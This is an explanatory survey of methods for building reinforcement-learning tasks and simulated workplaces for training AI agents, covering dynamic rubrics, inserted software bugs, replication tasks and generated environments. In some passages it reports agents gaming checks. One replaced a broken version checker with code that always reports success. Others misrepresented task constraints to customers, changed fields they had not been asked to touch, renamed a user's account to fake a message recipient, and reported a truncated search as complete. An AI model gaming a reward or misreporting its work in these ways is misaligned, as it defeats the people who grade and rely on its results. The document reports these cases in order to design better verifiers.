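One remedy is to change the rubric as the model changes during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports. During training, another model read several of its reports on the same question and wrote new criteria, including penalties for problems such as copying long passages from sources. The system dropped criteria on which every report scored the same and kept those on which scores varied most. The trained model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6.

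That figure combines the effect of changing the rubrics with the effect of rubric training in general. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested the first effect more directly in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They derived new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. The resulting model outperformed one trained on fixed human-written rubrics in an evaluation that used none of the new criteria.

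Judges can also compare whole answers without any criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess work on 30 legal tasks, using either pairwise comparisons or rubric scores. A language model had written each piece and had been told to make it excellent, good or intermediate. Rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for rankings from the rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

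However, the better work was usually longer, and length accounted for about two thirds of the amount by which the lawyers' preference for it exceeded chance. Training on such choices could therefore reward padding too. Comparing every pair of eight rollouts also takes 28 comparisons, while a rubric needs only eight gradings. And a preference alone doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer.

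Hiding some of the criteria takes less work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection at each training step, so the rubric varies between steps. This may discourage the policy from specializing in particular criteria. But if all criteria have equal weight and the same number remain each time, an answer's average reward over many random selections equals its score on the full rubric. The same answer therefore still scores best on average, and false claims still go unpenalized if the full rubric has no criterion against them.

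Trainers can instead keep some criteria, or a stronger judge, out of training and use them to decide when to stop. In Goel and colleagues' work, the training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's scores stopped rising with them, so the team used the checkpoint from step 100. If they had added the stronger model to the reward, they would have needed another independent judge to detect when the scores diverged again.

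## Building tasks backwards from a known answer

Whoever writes a rubric has to describe good work before anyone has done it. Trainers can avoid this by hiding or damaging part of a finished original and asking the policy to restore it. Creating such a task takes much less work than solving it. For example, a programmer may need an afternoon to find a bug that a program created instantly by deleting a line of code.

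### Inserting bugs into working code

Software projects keep records of thousands of bug fixes. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, undid 2,438 of these fixes from 11 Python projects to make tasks that the projects' own tests could score. The setup took about 200 hours of human work because old code often needs old versions of other software.

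Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, avoided most of that work by installing one recent version of each project and making new bugs in it:

1. A coding agent installs the project and runs its tests. A person then spends about eight minutes on the setup.
2. A program or a language model damages the code. The program makes mechanical edits, such as removing a condition or changing an operator. The model adds a mistake to a function, rewrites the function from its description alone, or undoes a change that programmers once made. Some tasks combine several bugs.
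3. The tests run again. Only bugs that break at least one previously passing test become tasks, which is about half of them.
4. A language model writes a bug report. The policy receives the report and the damaged code, and it succeeds if the broken tests pass again.

This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, which included bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. With reports for all of them, the price would still have been about five cents per task, compared with the usual $200 or more.

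The main results of SWE-Gym and SWE-smith come from imitation, not reinforcement learning. Researchers had stronger commercial models attempt the tasks, kept the attempts that passed the tests, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy them. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs that people have screened for clarity. Training on 491 attempts from SWE-Gym raised the model's success rate from 7.0% to 20.6%. The same base model reached 40.2% after training on 5,016 attempts from SWE-smith.

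How a bug arises may affect how much a model learns from repairing it. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that an agent inserted deliberately with bugs it caused accidentally while adding a feature. The accidental bugs involved about four files on average instead of one, and were harder to repair. A 32-billion-parameter model that already solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified gained nothing from imitating 1,200 repairs of deliberate bugs. Imitating the same number of repairs of accidental bugs raised its score to 51.9%, and reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs raised it to 52.4%.

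These differences are small. Adding 1,200 repairs from older collections, including SWE-smith, raised the score to between 50.5% and 50.7%, so the advantage of the accidental bugs is six or seven problems out of 500. A 14-billion-parameter model did not improve from imitating repairs of the accidental bugs.

### Whether more tasks keep helping

SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both report log-linear growth in performance, meaning that each doubling of some quantity adds about the same number of percentage points. In SWE-Gym, that quantity is the number of attempts the trained model makes at each test problem. A second model picks the most promising attempt, and the success rate rose from 20.6% with one attempt to 32.0% with sixteen. More training data also helped, with no sign of a limit, but only up to 491 examples. In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues drew 700 training examples from 4, 25, 50 or 100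 projects, and performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects.

Later studies with far more data differ on whether the gains level off. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model's success rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as the number of examples grew to 60,000, but the gains began to flatten after 48,000. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), success rose log-linearly with training steps for two model sizes and two kinds of agent software, and was still rising when training ended.

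Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't always help. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same training procedure on three collections of tasks. SWE-smith gave a success rate of 54.6% and SWE-Gym 54.8%, although SWE-smith has twenty times as many tasks. A new collection of 100,000 real tasks gave 64.0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on real bugs works better than training on inserted ones, and they found that SWE-smith's bugs were mostly logic errors. But SWE-Gym's bugs are also real, so realism can't explain why the new collection beat it by nine points. The new collection covers 5,200 projects instead of 11, but it is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size. In *CUA-GYM*, which covers models that operate a computer screen, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that going from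 10 to 80 environments brought gains that more practice data alone could not. Variety does seem to matter for these models.

A model that learns by imitation may plateau only because it has nearly caught up with the model it copies. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, but it needs tasks that the policy sometimes fails. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, tried to supply harder and more varied tasks by training a model on 13,407 real repairs to turn the corrected code back into the faulty version. After the model had generated 200 bugs per file, 88% of the usable ones were still distinct. Four recent coding models repaired only 17–37% of the bugs from the stronger version of the system, compared with 70–97% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

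Software engineers also judged these bugs more likely than real ones to occur in practice in 61% of comparisons. Since the real bugs had all occurred, this shows only that the invented ones look typical. Difficulty also doesn't guarantee that a bug is useful for training. When Yang and colleagues trained models on repairs of easier and harder bugs, the models' scores showed no clear trend with difficulty.

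### Rebuilding a whole program

The known answer can also be an entire program, which the trainer hides from the model. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call this replication training in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. The model gets a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the existing one. The verifier can compare what the two programs do instead of judging the code.

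The founders of Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, base their argument mainly on the supply of tasks. They estimate that the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1 would take a person about six years of continuous work. They think a developer would need roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks to spend as much computing on reinforcement learning as leading developers spend on a model's initial training. Existing software could provide that much work. Their essay is a forecast and reports no training results.

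There is better evidence about whether models can do such tasks at all. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with the evaluation group METR, models must rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. Each rebuilt program must match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, while a person would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the same model scored highest on the benchmark, at 56%, but every model tested failed on the most complex programs. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

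The tasks are hard enough to be useful for training, and models now have some chance of solving them, but each rollout is expensive. At $251 per attempt, a GRPO group of eight attempts at one task would cost about $2,000.

### Masking a passage of text

Trainers usually discard proofs and textbook explanations, which they can't check by running tests as they can with a program. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns this material into multiple-choice questions. A language model, GPT-5, finds an important stretch of reasoning in a text, replaces it with a blank, and writes several wrong alternatives in a similar style. The policy has to choose the original.

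One source text explains why adding ammonia to copper sulfate produces a dark blue solution. A blank replaces the equation for ammonia's reaction with water, and the wrong options are similar equations with incorrect products. The verifier only has to compare the chosen letter with the right one. The method produced more than 700,000 tasks from mathematics forums, science textbooks and programming problems without tests.

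Lu and colleagues also tried having the policy write the missing passage and a model judge compare it with the original. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling in the blank. When the policy chose from three options, the tasks were too easy because it could rule out the wrong ones. With nine options, more than 70% of tasks produced both successes and failures in 16 attempts, a mix that GRPO requires.

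That figure overstates how many of the tasks are useful. A policy that picked at random among nine options would have a $1-(8/9)^{16}$, or about 85%, chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Nearly all groups with a success would also contain failures. A mixed group can therefore come from luck, as with yes/no forecasts.

Training still improved the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already had more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and only about a quarter of its 136,000 original tasks still gave mixed results. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the original tasks raised its science score by 0.13 points, while adding the masked texts raised it by 3.48. Its mathematics and programming scores also rose by about two points or more with the new tasks, compared with less than one without them. Most of the tests were not multiple choice, so the model had learned more than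 how to eliminate options. The scores kept rising throughout the extra training, but the experiment only compared training with and without the new tasks, so it doesn't show how much each further task adds.

They then made 180,000 tasks from web pages about cybersecurity, a field with no public tasks of this kind. After 100 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from a multiple-choice test of knowledge about security threats, where the score rose by ten points, compared with 2.3 and 0.7 points on the other two.

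### Predicting the next words

The simplest answer to hide is the text that comes next in a document. Language models already learn to predict this text in their initial training, but they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) directly. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model reason before each prediction. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the start of the real continuation and ended where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO to compare eight attempts at the same position, and skipped positions that a smaller model could easily predict.

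The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. On the hardest positions, accuracy rose from 20.4% for direct prediction by the original model to 23.8% for the trained model with reasoning. The trained model also scored two to three points higher on two broad sets of exam questions. After both models went through ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the one trained on next words scored 58.3% and the other 52.7%, a lead of about 11 questions on a 200-question test.

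Dong and colleagues measured next-token accuracy at six points in training, up to 1,200 steps, and fitted the curve

$$P(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+P^*,$$

where $C$ is the computing used and $P$ is the accuracy. As accuracy was rising, $A$ is negative, and the curve climbs ever more slowly towards a ceiling at $P^*$. The gains had not stopped, but the fitted formula itself implies that they eventually would. It also measures growth with computing on one small collection, so it can't show what a larger or more varied one would add.

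The method could in principle turn almost any text into training tasks, but with eight attempts of up to 8,000 tokens each, learning from one position in a document can require generating 64,000 tokens. The exact-match requirement is also very strict. In one of the paper's examples, the text reads "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size", so a policy that answered "magnitude" would get no reward. *RLP* (2025) replaces the exact match with a reward that needs no verifier and can apply throughout ordinary web pages and academic papers.

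### When the original is not the best answer

The methods differ in how they treat a correct answer that isn't the original:

| What the trainer hides | What the verifier checks | Can a different correct answer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A working piece of code | Test results | Yes, if the tests pass |
| A whole program | The program's output | Yes, if the output is identical |
| A passage of text | The chosen option | No |
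| The next words | The exact text | No |

Decisions are closer to the bottom of this table. In the example of the firm considering a higher price, suppose a trainer collects 100 past pricing decisions, of which 60 were the best available. A policy that always finds the best price matches the managers 60% of the time. If the other 40 decisions were wrong in unpredictable ways, the mistakes average out over many examples, so no policy can do better and training still favours the best price. But if managers regularly charged too much when their rivals had just raised prices, a policy can learn that shared mistake from the examples and score above 60% by repeating it.

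A verifier that accepts equivalent answers reduces this problem. A policy can then fix a bug more elegantly than the original programmer did and still earn full reward. But the verifier may also accept wrong answers. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) cites an audit of apparently successful repairs on the original SWE-bench, which found that 31% had passed tests too weak to show whether the repair was correct. In another 33%, the bug report had revealed the solution.

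Who writes the check also matters. In *CUA-GYM*, one agent creates the finished state of a computer task, and a second writes the check from the task description without seeing how the first agent worked. A check written with that knowledge tends to test whether the policy followed the first agent's steps. For work that a program cannot check against a known answer, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, have policies reproduce scientific papers, then grade the results with automatically generated rubrics. These rubrics have the same weaknesses as rubrics drawn from documents.

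Accepting equivalent answers doesn't help if the original answer is wrong. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the policy had to rebuild a program that checks whether a software version meets a set of conditions. The supplied program was broken and reported success for every input. The policy noticed, wrote a replacement that always reported success, and received full reward. A correct replacement would have produced different results from the original and failed.

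The method also needs a record of finished work. Public code shows what programmers produced but little of the discussion that led to it, and a company's files may contain the final budget but not the alternatives its managers rejected in a meeting. The method is better suited to office work that consists of correcting or reproducing something. For example, a program could move a few entries in a finished set of accounts to the wrong categories and check whether the policy puts them back. If every set had been altered this way, the policy would learn to expect errors in all of them, so the trainer would also need to include some unaltered sets and reward the policy for leaving them alone.

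## Simulated workplaces whose records can be inspected

Trainers can hide a finished original only if someone has kept one. For work such as handling a customer's complaint, they can instead build a copy of an office's software and fill it with invented customers, orders and messages. The policy works in this copy with the kinds of tools an employee would use, and a state check then uses the records to determine the result.

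### Why it helps to own the database

The builder of a simulated office knows every record it contained before an attempt and can see every record that changed. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests models on simulated office services, compares the database before and after each attempt to check, for example, whether an email went to the right person or a meeting has the right time. Unlike a model judge, this comparison always gives the same result for the same records.

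The builder can also restore the starting records, so GRPO can compare many attempts at the same task. Each attempt needs its own copy of the database, or a refund issued in one attempt would still be there when the next began.

Reading the records also catches failed actions that the policy did not detect. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) changed its tasks so that models described their changes in text instead of making them. Both of the models tested did better on the text version, where a failed write or a missing file could not lower their scores.

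### One refund, from request to reward

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a Microsoft simulator with 507 test tasks in retail, travel, insurance and staff support. In one of its standard situations, a customer wants a refund for part of an order. The details below are invented.

A customer writes that her headset is broken and asks for a refund. She has bought two headsets, which arrived 12 and 50 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days.

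| Record | Before | After a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1042: headset, $60, arrived 12 days ago | Delivered | Refunded |
| Order 1042: keyboard, $90, arrived 12 days ago | Delivered | Delivered |
| Order 977: headset, $60, arrived 50 days ago | Delivered | Delivered |
| Refunds to this customer | None | One, for $60 |

The policy has tools for looking up customers, orders and shop rules, and for issuing refunds. A language model plays the customer and gives further details only when asked. A successful attempt might go like this:

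1. The policy looks up the customer and finds both headsets.
2. It asks which one is broken, and she answers that it is the newer one.
3. It reads the returns rule and confirms that order 1042 qualifies.
4. It refunds $60 for the headset in that order and tells her so.

The verifier then runs several checks on the final records. An attempt earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, as with a rubric's full pass rate. Here, the checks require one $60 refund for the right headset and no other changes. They ignore the order of the steps, so a policy that reads the returns rule first can also pass.

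| What the policy does | Right headset refunded? | Unwanted change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the newer headset | Yes | None | 1 |
| Refunds all of order 1042 | Yes | Keyboard refunded | 0 |
| Issues the refund twice | Yes | Extra $60 paid | 0 |
| Refunds the headset and edits her address | Yes | Address changed | 0 |
| Only tells her that the refund is done | No | None | 0 |

A verifier that looked only for the headset refund would pass the first four attempts. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports an actual case of this, in which three models caused damage in 20 attempts at one task. In 18 of these, they left the status field alone but altered other fields, such as the description or the closing notes. The environment's verifier counted all 18 as successes because it checked only the fields named in the goal.

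The builder also has to decide which changes are acceptable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this means specifying which records and fields the model may edit and whether it may notify anyone. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's customer-support simulator, where the refund tool also automatically updates the order and adds a note to the support ticket. A check that allowed only the refund itself would reject every correct refund.

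Uber's verifier compares the number of records before and after an attempt. That would catch a second refund but not an edited address, so a count can't replace a comparison of the contents. The comparison also needs testing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) deliberately damaged its databases before the experiment to confirm that its program detected the damage.

Records of orders and refunds don't show whether the agent told the customer the truth. When Arora and colleagues rewarded only the outcome, about 40% of the rewarded attempts misrepresented some constraint on the task. They therefore also compare the agent's factual claims with the data its tools returned. Thinkingbox uses yes-or-no criteria to grade the final reply in 30 of its 507 tasks.

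Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on these checks using GRPO, which raised its pass rate on Thinkingbox from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 66.5%, but passed all 20 of its attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. A shop that handles thousands of refunds would need much greater consistency.

### TheAgentCompany, an early simulated firm

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small software company with working programs for code, files, project management and chat, and with language models playing the coworkers. The 175 tasks covered programming, administration, finance and other office work, and programs checked most of the results. The best model completed 24% of the tasks in the original tests and 30.3% in a later version of the paper.

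One model couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A verifier that searched for a message to someone of that name could have passed this attempt. A full comparison of the records would have revealed the renamed account.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models tested. But researchers have continued to build on the simulated company. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), for example, used it to test models with a much larger set of tools.

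*WorkWorlds* (2026) identifies a limitation of TheAgentCompany and similar simulators: each task creates or resets its own environment. A mistake in one task therefore can't cause trouble in a later one, as it might in a real office. Resetting makes attempts comparable but removes much of what makes long-term work difficult. Xu and colleagues also kept TheAgentCompany's tasks fairly simple so that programs could check them, and left out work such as thinking of new products.

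### Corecraft

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do customer support at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The shop, built by their employer, Surge AI, has more than 2,500 entities of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, warranties and rules about which parts fit together. The model has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders, processing returns and checking whether a set of parts is compatible.

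The shop reproduces some of the inconveniences of real office software. Its order search returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for one product, the search returned ten, the earliest from 18 November, and GPT-5.2 reported them as the full list.

The researchers split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through the training tasks. Each task had 16 rollouts, each with its own copy of the shop. The share of test tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.49% and GPT-5.1 scored 36.86%.

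A model judge graded the final response against criteria written by experts, and the training reward was the share of criteria met. One criterion requires the response to identify that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. The builders could inspect the shop's database, but the reward did not include a check of its state. A judge that reads only the response could accept a false statement that the model being trained had processed a return. The paper argues that narrow factual criteria make the judge reliable, but it gives no error rate.

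The trained model also improved on three benchmarks from outside Surge AI:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer-service conversations | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

Toolathlon is the best evidence of transfer because its tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, have little to do with selling computer parts. After training, the model passed about seven more of the 108 tasks. It also became more consistent, passing 19 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10.

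These results show that training in one simulated shop can improve a model's work elsewhere, but not which features of the shop were responsible. Mehta and colleagues credit its realism, varied tasks and expert criteria, but they did not train a second copy of the model in a simpler environment for comparison. Practice with almost any set of tools might have produced some of the gain. The experiment also covers only one model, and Surge AI, which sells training environments, has a commercial interest in the result.

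GLM 4.6 may already have had similar training. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to Z.ai, the model's developer, and that these environments contributed a great deal to GLM 4.6. If so, the experiment measured the benefit of adding one more environment, which could be smaller or larger than the benefit of the first.

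### Testing outside the training environment

Corecraft's 150 test tasks use the same shop, tools and rules as its training tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a later Surge AI paper, explains why such tests can't establish transfer. A policy may learn the quirks of an environment's tools or grader, and knowing them will help it just as much on new tasks in the same environment.

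For that paper, Surge AI trained a Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks, using programs to check the final state. The model improved by 2.8 to 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks, two of which test software work that the training tasks did not include. On one of these two, it also ran a formal test of its work in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%.

Some of the improvement may come from imitation rather than reinforcement learning, since the model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. The largest gain was on Toolathlon, which had inspired the training tasks and supplied some of their tools. The results also come from a single training run.

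Mercor, another company that sells training data, tested its model in simulated companies that had not appeared in training, which is harder than testing it on new tasks in familiar companies. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on 1,928 tasks in consulting, banking and law raised a large Qwen3.5 model's pass rate on 480 other tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. Much of the gain remained when the model worked through different software with different tools. However, Mercor created both the training and test tasks.

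### What 1,000 tasks cost

Barber and Denain's price estimates give a cost range for a training set the size of Corecraft's. The low estimate below assumes a copy of a simple website and the cheapest tasks, and the high estimate assumes a copy of a complex product and tasks priced at the top of the usual range.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks at $200 or $2,000 each | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
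| Copy of the software | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Computing at $2,400 per task | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Total | $2,620,000 | $4,700,000 |

Computing makes up 92% of the low total and 51% of the high one. Even the $300,000 software copy adds only $300 per task when spread over 1,000 tasks. Exclusive rights can matter more, since two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five.

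In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, industry insiders reported more recent prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete recording of a piece of office work. These prices fall mostly within the earlier range for tasks, but a recording still needs a verifier before it can be used as a reinforcement learning task.

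Expert labour is a large part of the cost. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October. At that rate, the full price of a $2,000 task would cover only five hours of work. TheAgentCompany took about 3,000 hours to make, or 17 hours per task.

Mercor's revenue, which includes other kinds of training data besides simulated workplaces, gives some idea of the size of the wider market. It was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, and roughly two thirds went to contractors. In July, Mercor expanded further into simulated workplaces by buying Deeptune, which builds them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys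 Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026).

Spending on environments alone is harder to estimate. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but EconoTimes notes that the estimate has no separate figure for environments.

### How hard the tasks should be

Laboratories want tasks that the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward. With 16 rollouts per group, as in Corecraft, and a pass-or-fail reward, a task that the policy solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in 28% of groups. This rises to 56% of groups at a solve rate of 5%, and to over 99% at a solve rate of 30%.

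One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with solve rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable as the policy improves. Others may be impossible because the task contains a mistake. A second expert can check for this by trying to solve the task without seeing the answer.

The same discussion put the threshold for replacing a task at a solve rate of around 70%. At that rate, almost every group of 16 attempts would still include both passes and failures, so the task would provide a training signal. The reason for replacing it is probably that compute is better used on tasks where the policy has more left to learn.

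The right difficulty therefore depends on the model. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of Thinkingbox's tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 11% every time, so 78% of the tasks gave mixed results. Many of the same tasks would be useless for Claude Opus 5, which solved nearly half of the tasks every time. Suppliers have to keep making harder tasks as models improve.

Partial credit makes some hard tasks usable sooner. In Surge AI's later experiment, the untrained model fully solved only 16.8% of tasks at least once in four attempts. The trainers gave credit for each criterion met and a minimum reward for effort, such as using several different tools. With these changes, 82.7% of tasks produced some reward. But the minimum also lets a policy earn up to 0.4 without completing any of the work.

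### Why quality control limits supply

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. Suppliers have to make sure contractors test their tasks and don't just have a language model write them. Another interviewee complained that many website copies have too many bugs to be useful.

Such bugs can be hard to see from the scores alone. When Mercor examined its model's failed attempts, it found that the tool for editing presentations returned an empty result even when an edit had succeeded. Some programming packages the model needed were also missing. Fixing these and similar problems, and improving how the software handled errors and long outputs, raised a smaller model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. If Mercor had trained the model first, it would have used computing power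 to teach the model to work around the faults.

Mercor also found that its model struggled to learn tasks whose verifier compared files before and after an attempt. The program that extracted the files' contents was the cause, and the model could learn the tasks once Mercor replaced it. A state check therefore depends on software that reads the state correctly, and slides and spreadsheets are harder to read correctly than rows in a database.

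Having language models generate the environments would reduce labour costs, but someone would still have to find faults like these. Buyers are also becoming stricter. 虎嗅 reports that laboratories now measure whether purchased data improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. Even careful screening by people can miss many faults. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 screened software bugs, and an audit of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%.

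## Generating training environments in bulk

A thousand website replicas at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, excluding the cost of writing tasks for them. Language models can now produce environments for far less, in two ways. A model can write an application as ordinary code, together with its database, tasks and checks, and the policy then trains in the finished program. Or a language model can simulate the application, generating a response each time the policy acts.

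### From a short description to a working application

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments with an average of 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code each. The steps follow the order in which engineers plan software. Take an invented example, the booking system of a dental clinic:

1. **Scenario.** Starting from the names of 100 popular sites, the model describes possible applications. A filter keeps those that create and change records and drops near-duplicates.
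2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten requests for each application, such as moving Ms Weber's check-up to the first free slot next week.
3. **Database.** The model works out which tables the requests need and fills them with sample records, including Ms Weber, her check-up and some free slots.
4. **Tools.** The model designs the tools, such as one that lists free slots, and then writes the code that lets them read and change the database.
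5. **Checks.** For each request, the model writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The pipeline runs the code the model has written and returns any error message to the model for correction, up to five times. Over 85% of the components worked at the first attempt, and the model fees came to less than a dollar per environment. To save money, the pipeline accepts errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage. If the database, the sample data and the code each had a 10% chance of an error, independently of one another, about 27% of environments ($1-0.9^3$) would contain at least one. Running the code also reveals only crashes. For example, a tool that moves Ms Weber's appointment but leaves her old slot marked as taken runs without an error message.

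Because of such faults, the checking programs don't set the reward by themselves. A model judge reads their findings and a record of the attempt, and it can attribute a failure to the environment instead of the policy. This brings back some of the unreliability of model judges, though the judge can at least see the database changes.

*Agent World Model* reports that training only in these environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark, from 53.83 to 65.94. On MCP-Universe, a harder tool-use benchmark, the score rose from 6.70 to 11.17. The environments were not designed around either benchmark, so the gains are evidence of transfer.

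### Copying real software and repairing the copy

Agent World Model relies on what a language model has already learned about applications. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead recorded people using real software and had a coding agent build replicas from the recordings. The first versions typically had buttons that did nothing, and each replica needed three to five rounds of human review. The team made only six replicas, covering email, calendars and similar services. It also trained its models on attempts from live websites, so their scores don't isolate the replicas' contribution.

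*CUA-GYM* automates the review. One agent plans a web application, a second writes it, and a third tries every control and reports any difference from the plan. The team used data on occupations and software use to choose 94 applications to imitate. The same application can be loaded with different records, so one mail program can provide an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Training raised a large Qwen3.5 model's success rate from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs. On WebArena, whose websites did not appear in training, the rate rose only from 54.0% to 56.0%.

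*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) starts with the workflows that an application must support. It turns these into claims that agents can test, and repairs the application until at least 95% of the claims hold. When the policy later fails a task, other agents check whether the fault lies in the policy, the application, the task or the verifier.

Many failures came from faults in the environment. On a lodging site, agents couldn't reliably set the number of guests, so bookings that depended on it failed. Fixing the control raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. After repairs to a forum, 36 tasks in a group of 37 were solved, up from none. In a chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.

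Pandya and colleagues also tested whether an environment needs long, connected workflows. They trained one model on short, separate tasks and another on tasks in which early steps affect later ones, then tested both on two live websites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the untrained model scored 80%, the model trained on short tasks 75%, and the model trained on connected tasks 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the five-point drop on Allrecipes is about two tasks and is weak evidence that training on short tasks does harm. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face is better evidence that connected workflows help.

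Those models learned by imitating GPT-5.4's successful attempts. In a separate run, reinforcement learning in five of the environments raised the score on 125 new tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

### Establishing the answer before writing the question

When a model writes the request first, the request can easily require something the database doesn't contain. The system in *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) instead starts with a blueprint, which sets out the records and steps that lead to a valid answer and how the verifier will identify one. It then builds the database.

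In the main example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The blueprint requires the policy to select the region's metal-parts deliveries for the third quarter of 2026, calculate how many arrived on time, and compare the result with the company's target. The manager doesn't specify the type of part or the measure, so the policy has to find both in the data.

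The database also contains traps, such as an 85% target for a different measure, eight deliveries that now belong to another region, and twelve with an outdated product label. The log shows 50 rows at a time, but the calculation covers 96 deliveries. The right answer is that 78 of the 96 arrived on time, or 81.25%, which is below the 90% target. The system calculates this figure by running the blueprint's steps on the finished database, because a number the model proposed earlier could be wrong. It also checks that no other answer is equally defensible.

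Noronha and colleagues can make tasks harder by adding traps or making requests vaguer. On a harder setting, their system produced 350 candidate tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.3 out of 1 on 57% of them. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and the model averaged below 0.3 on 39% of those. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to 109, so faults in the tasks caused much of the apparent difficulty. A trainer who kept only the tasks that a strong model fails would collect many broken ones. The blueprint reduces such faults but doesn't prevent them, since 70 candidates were still unusable after repair.

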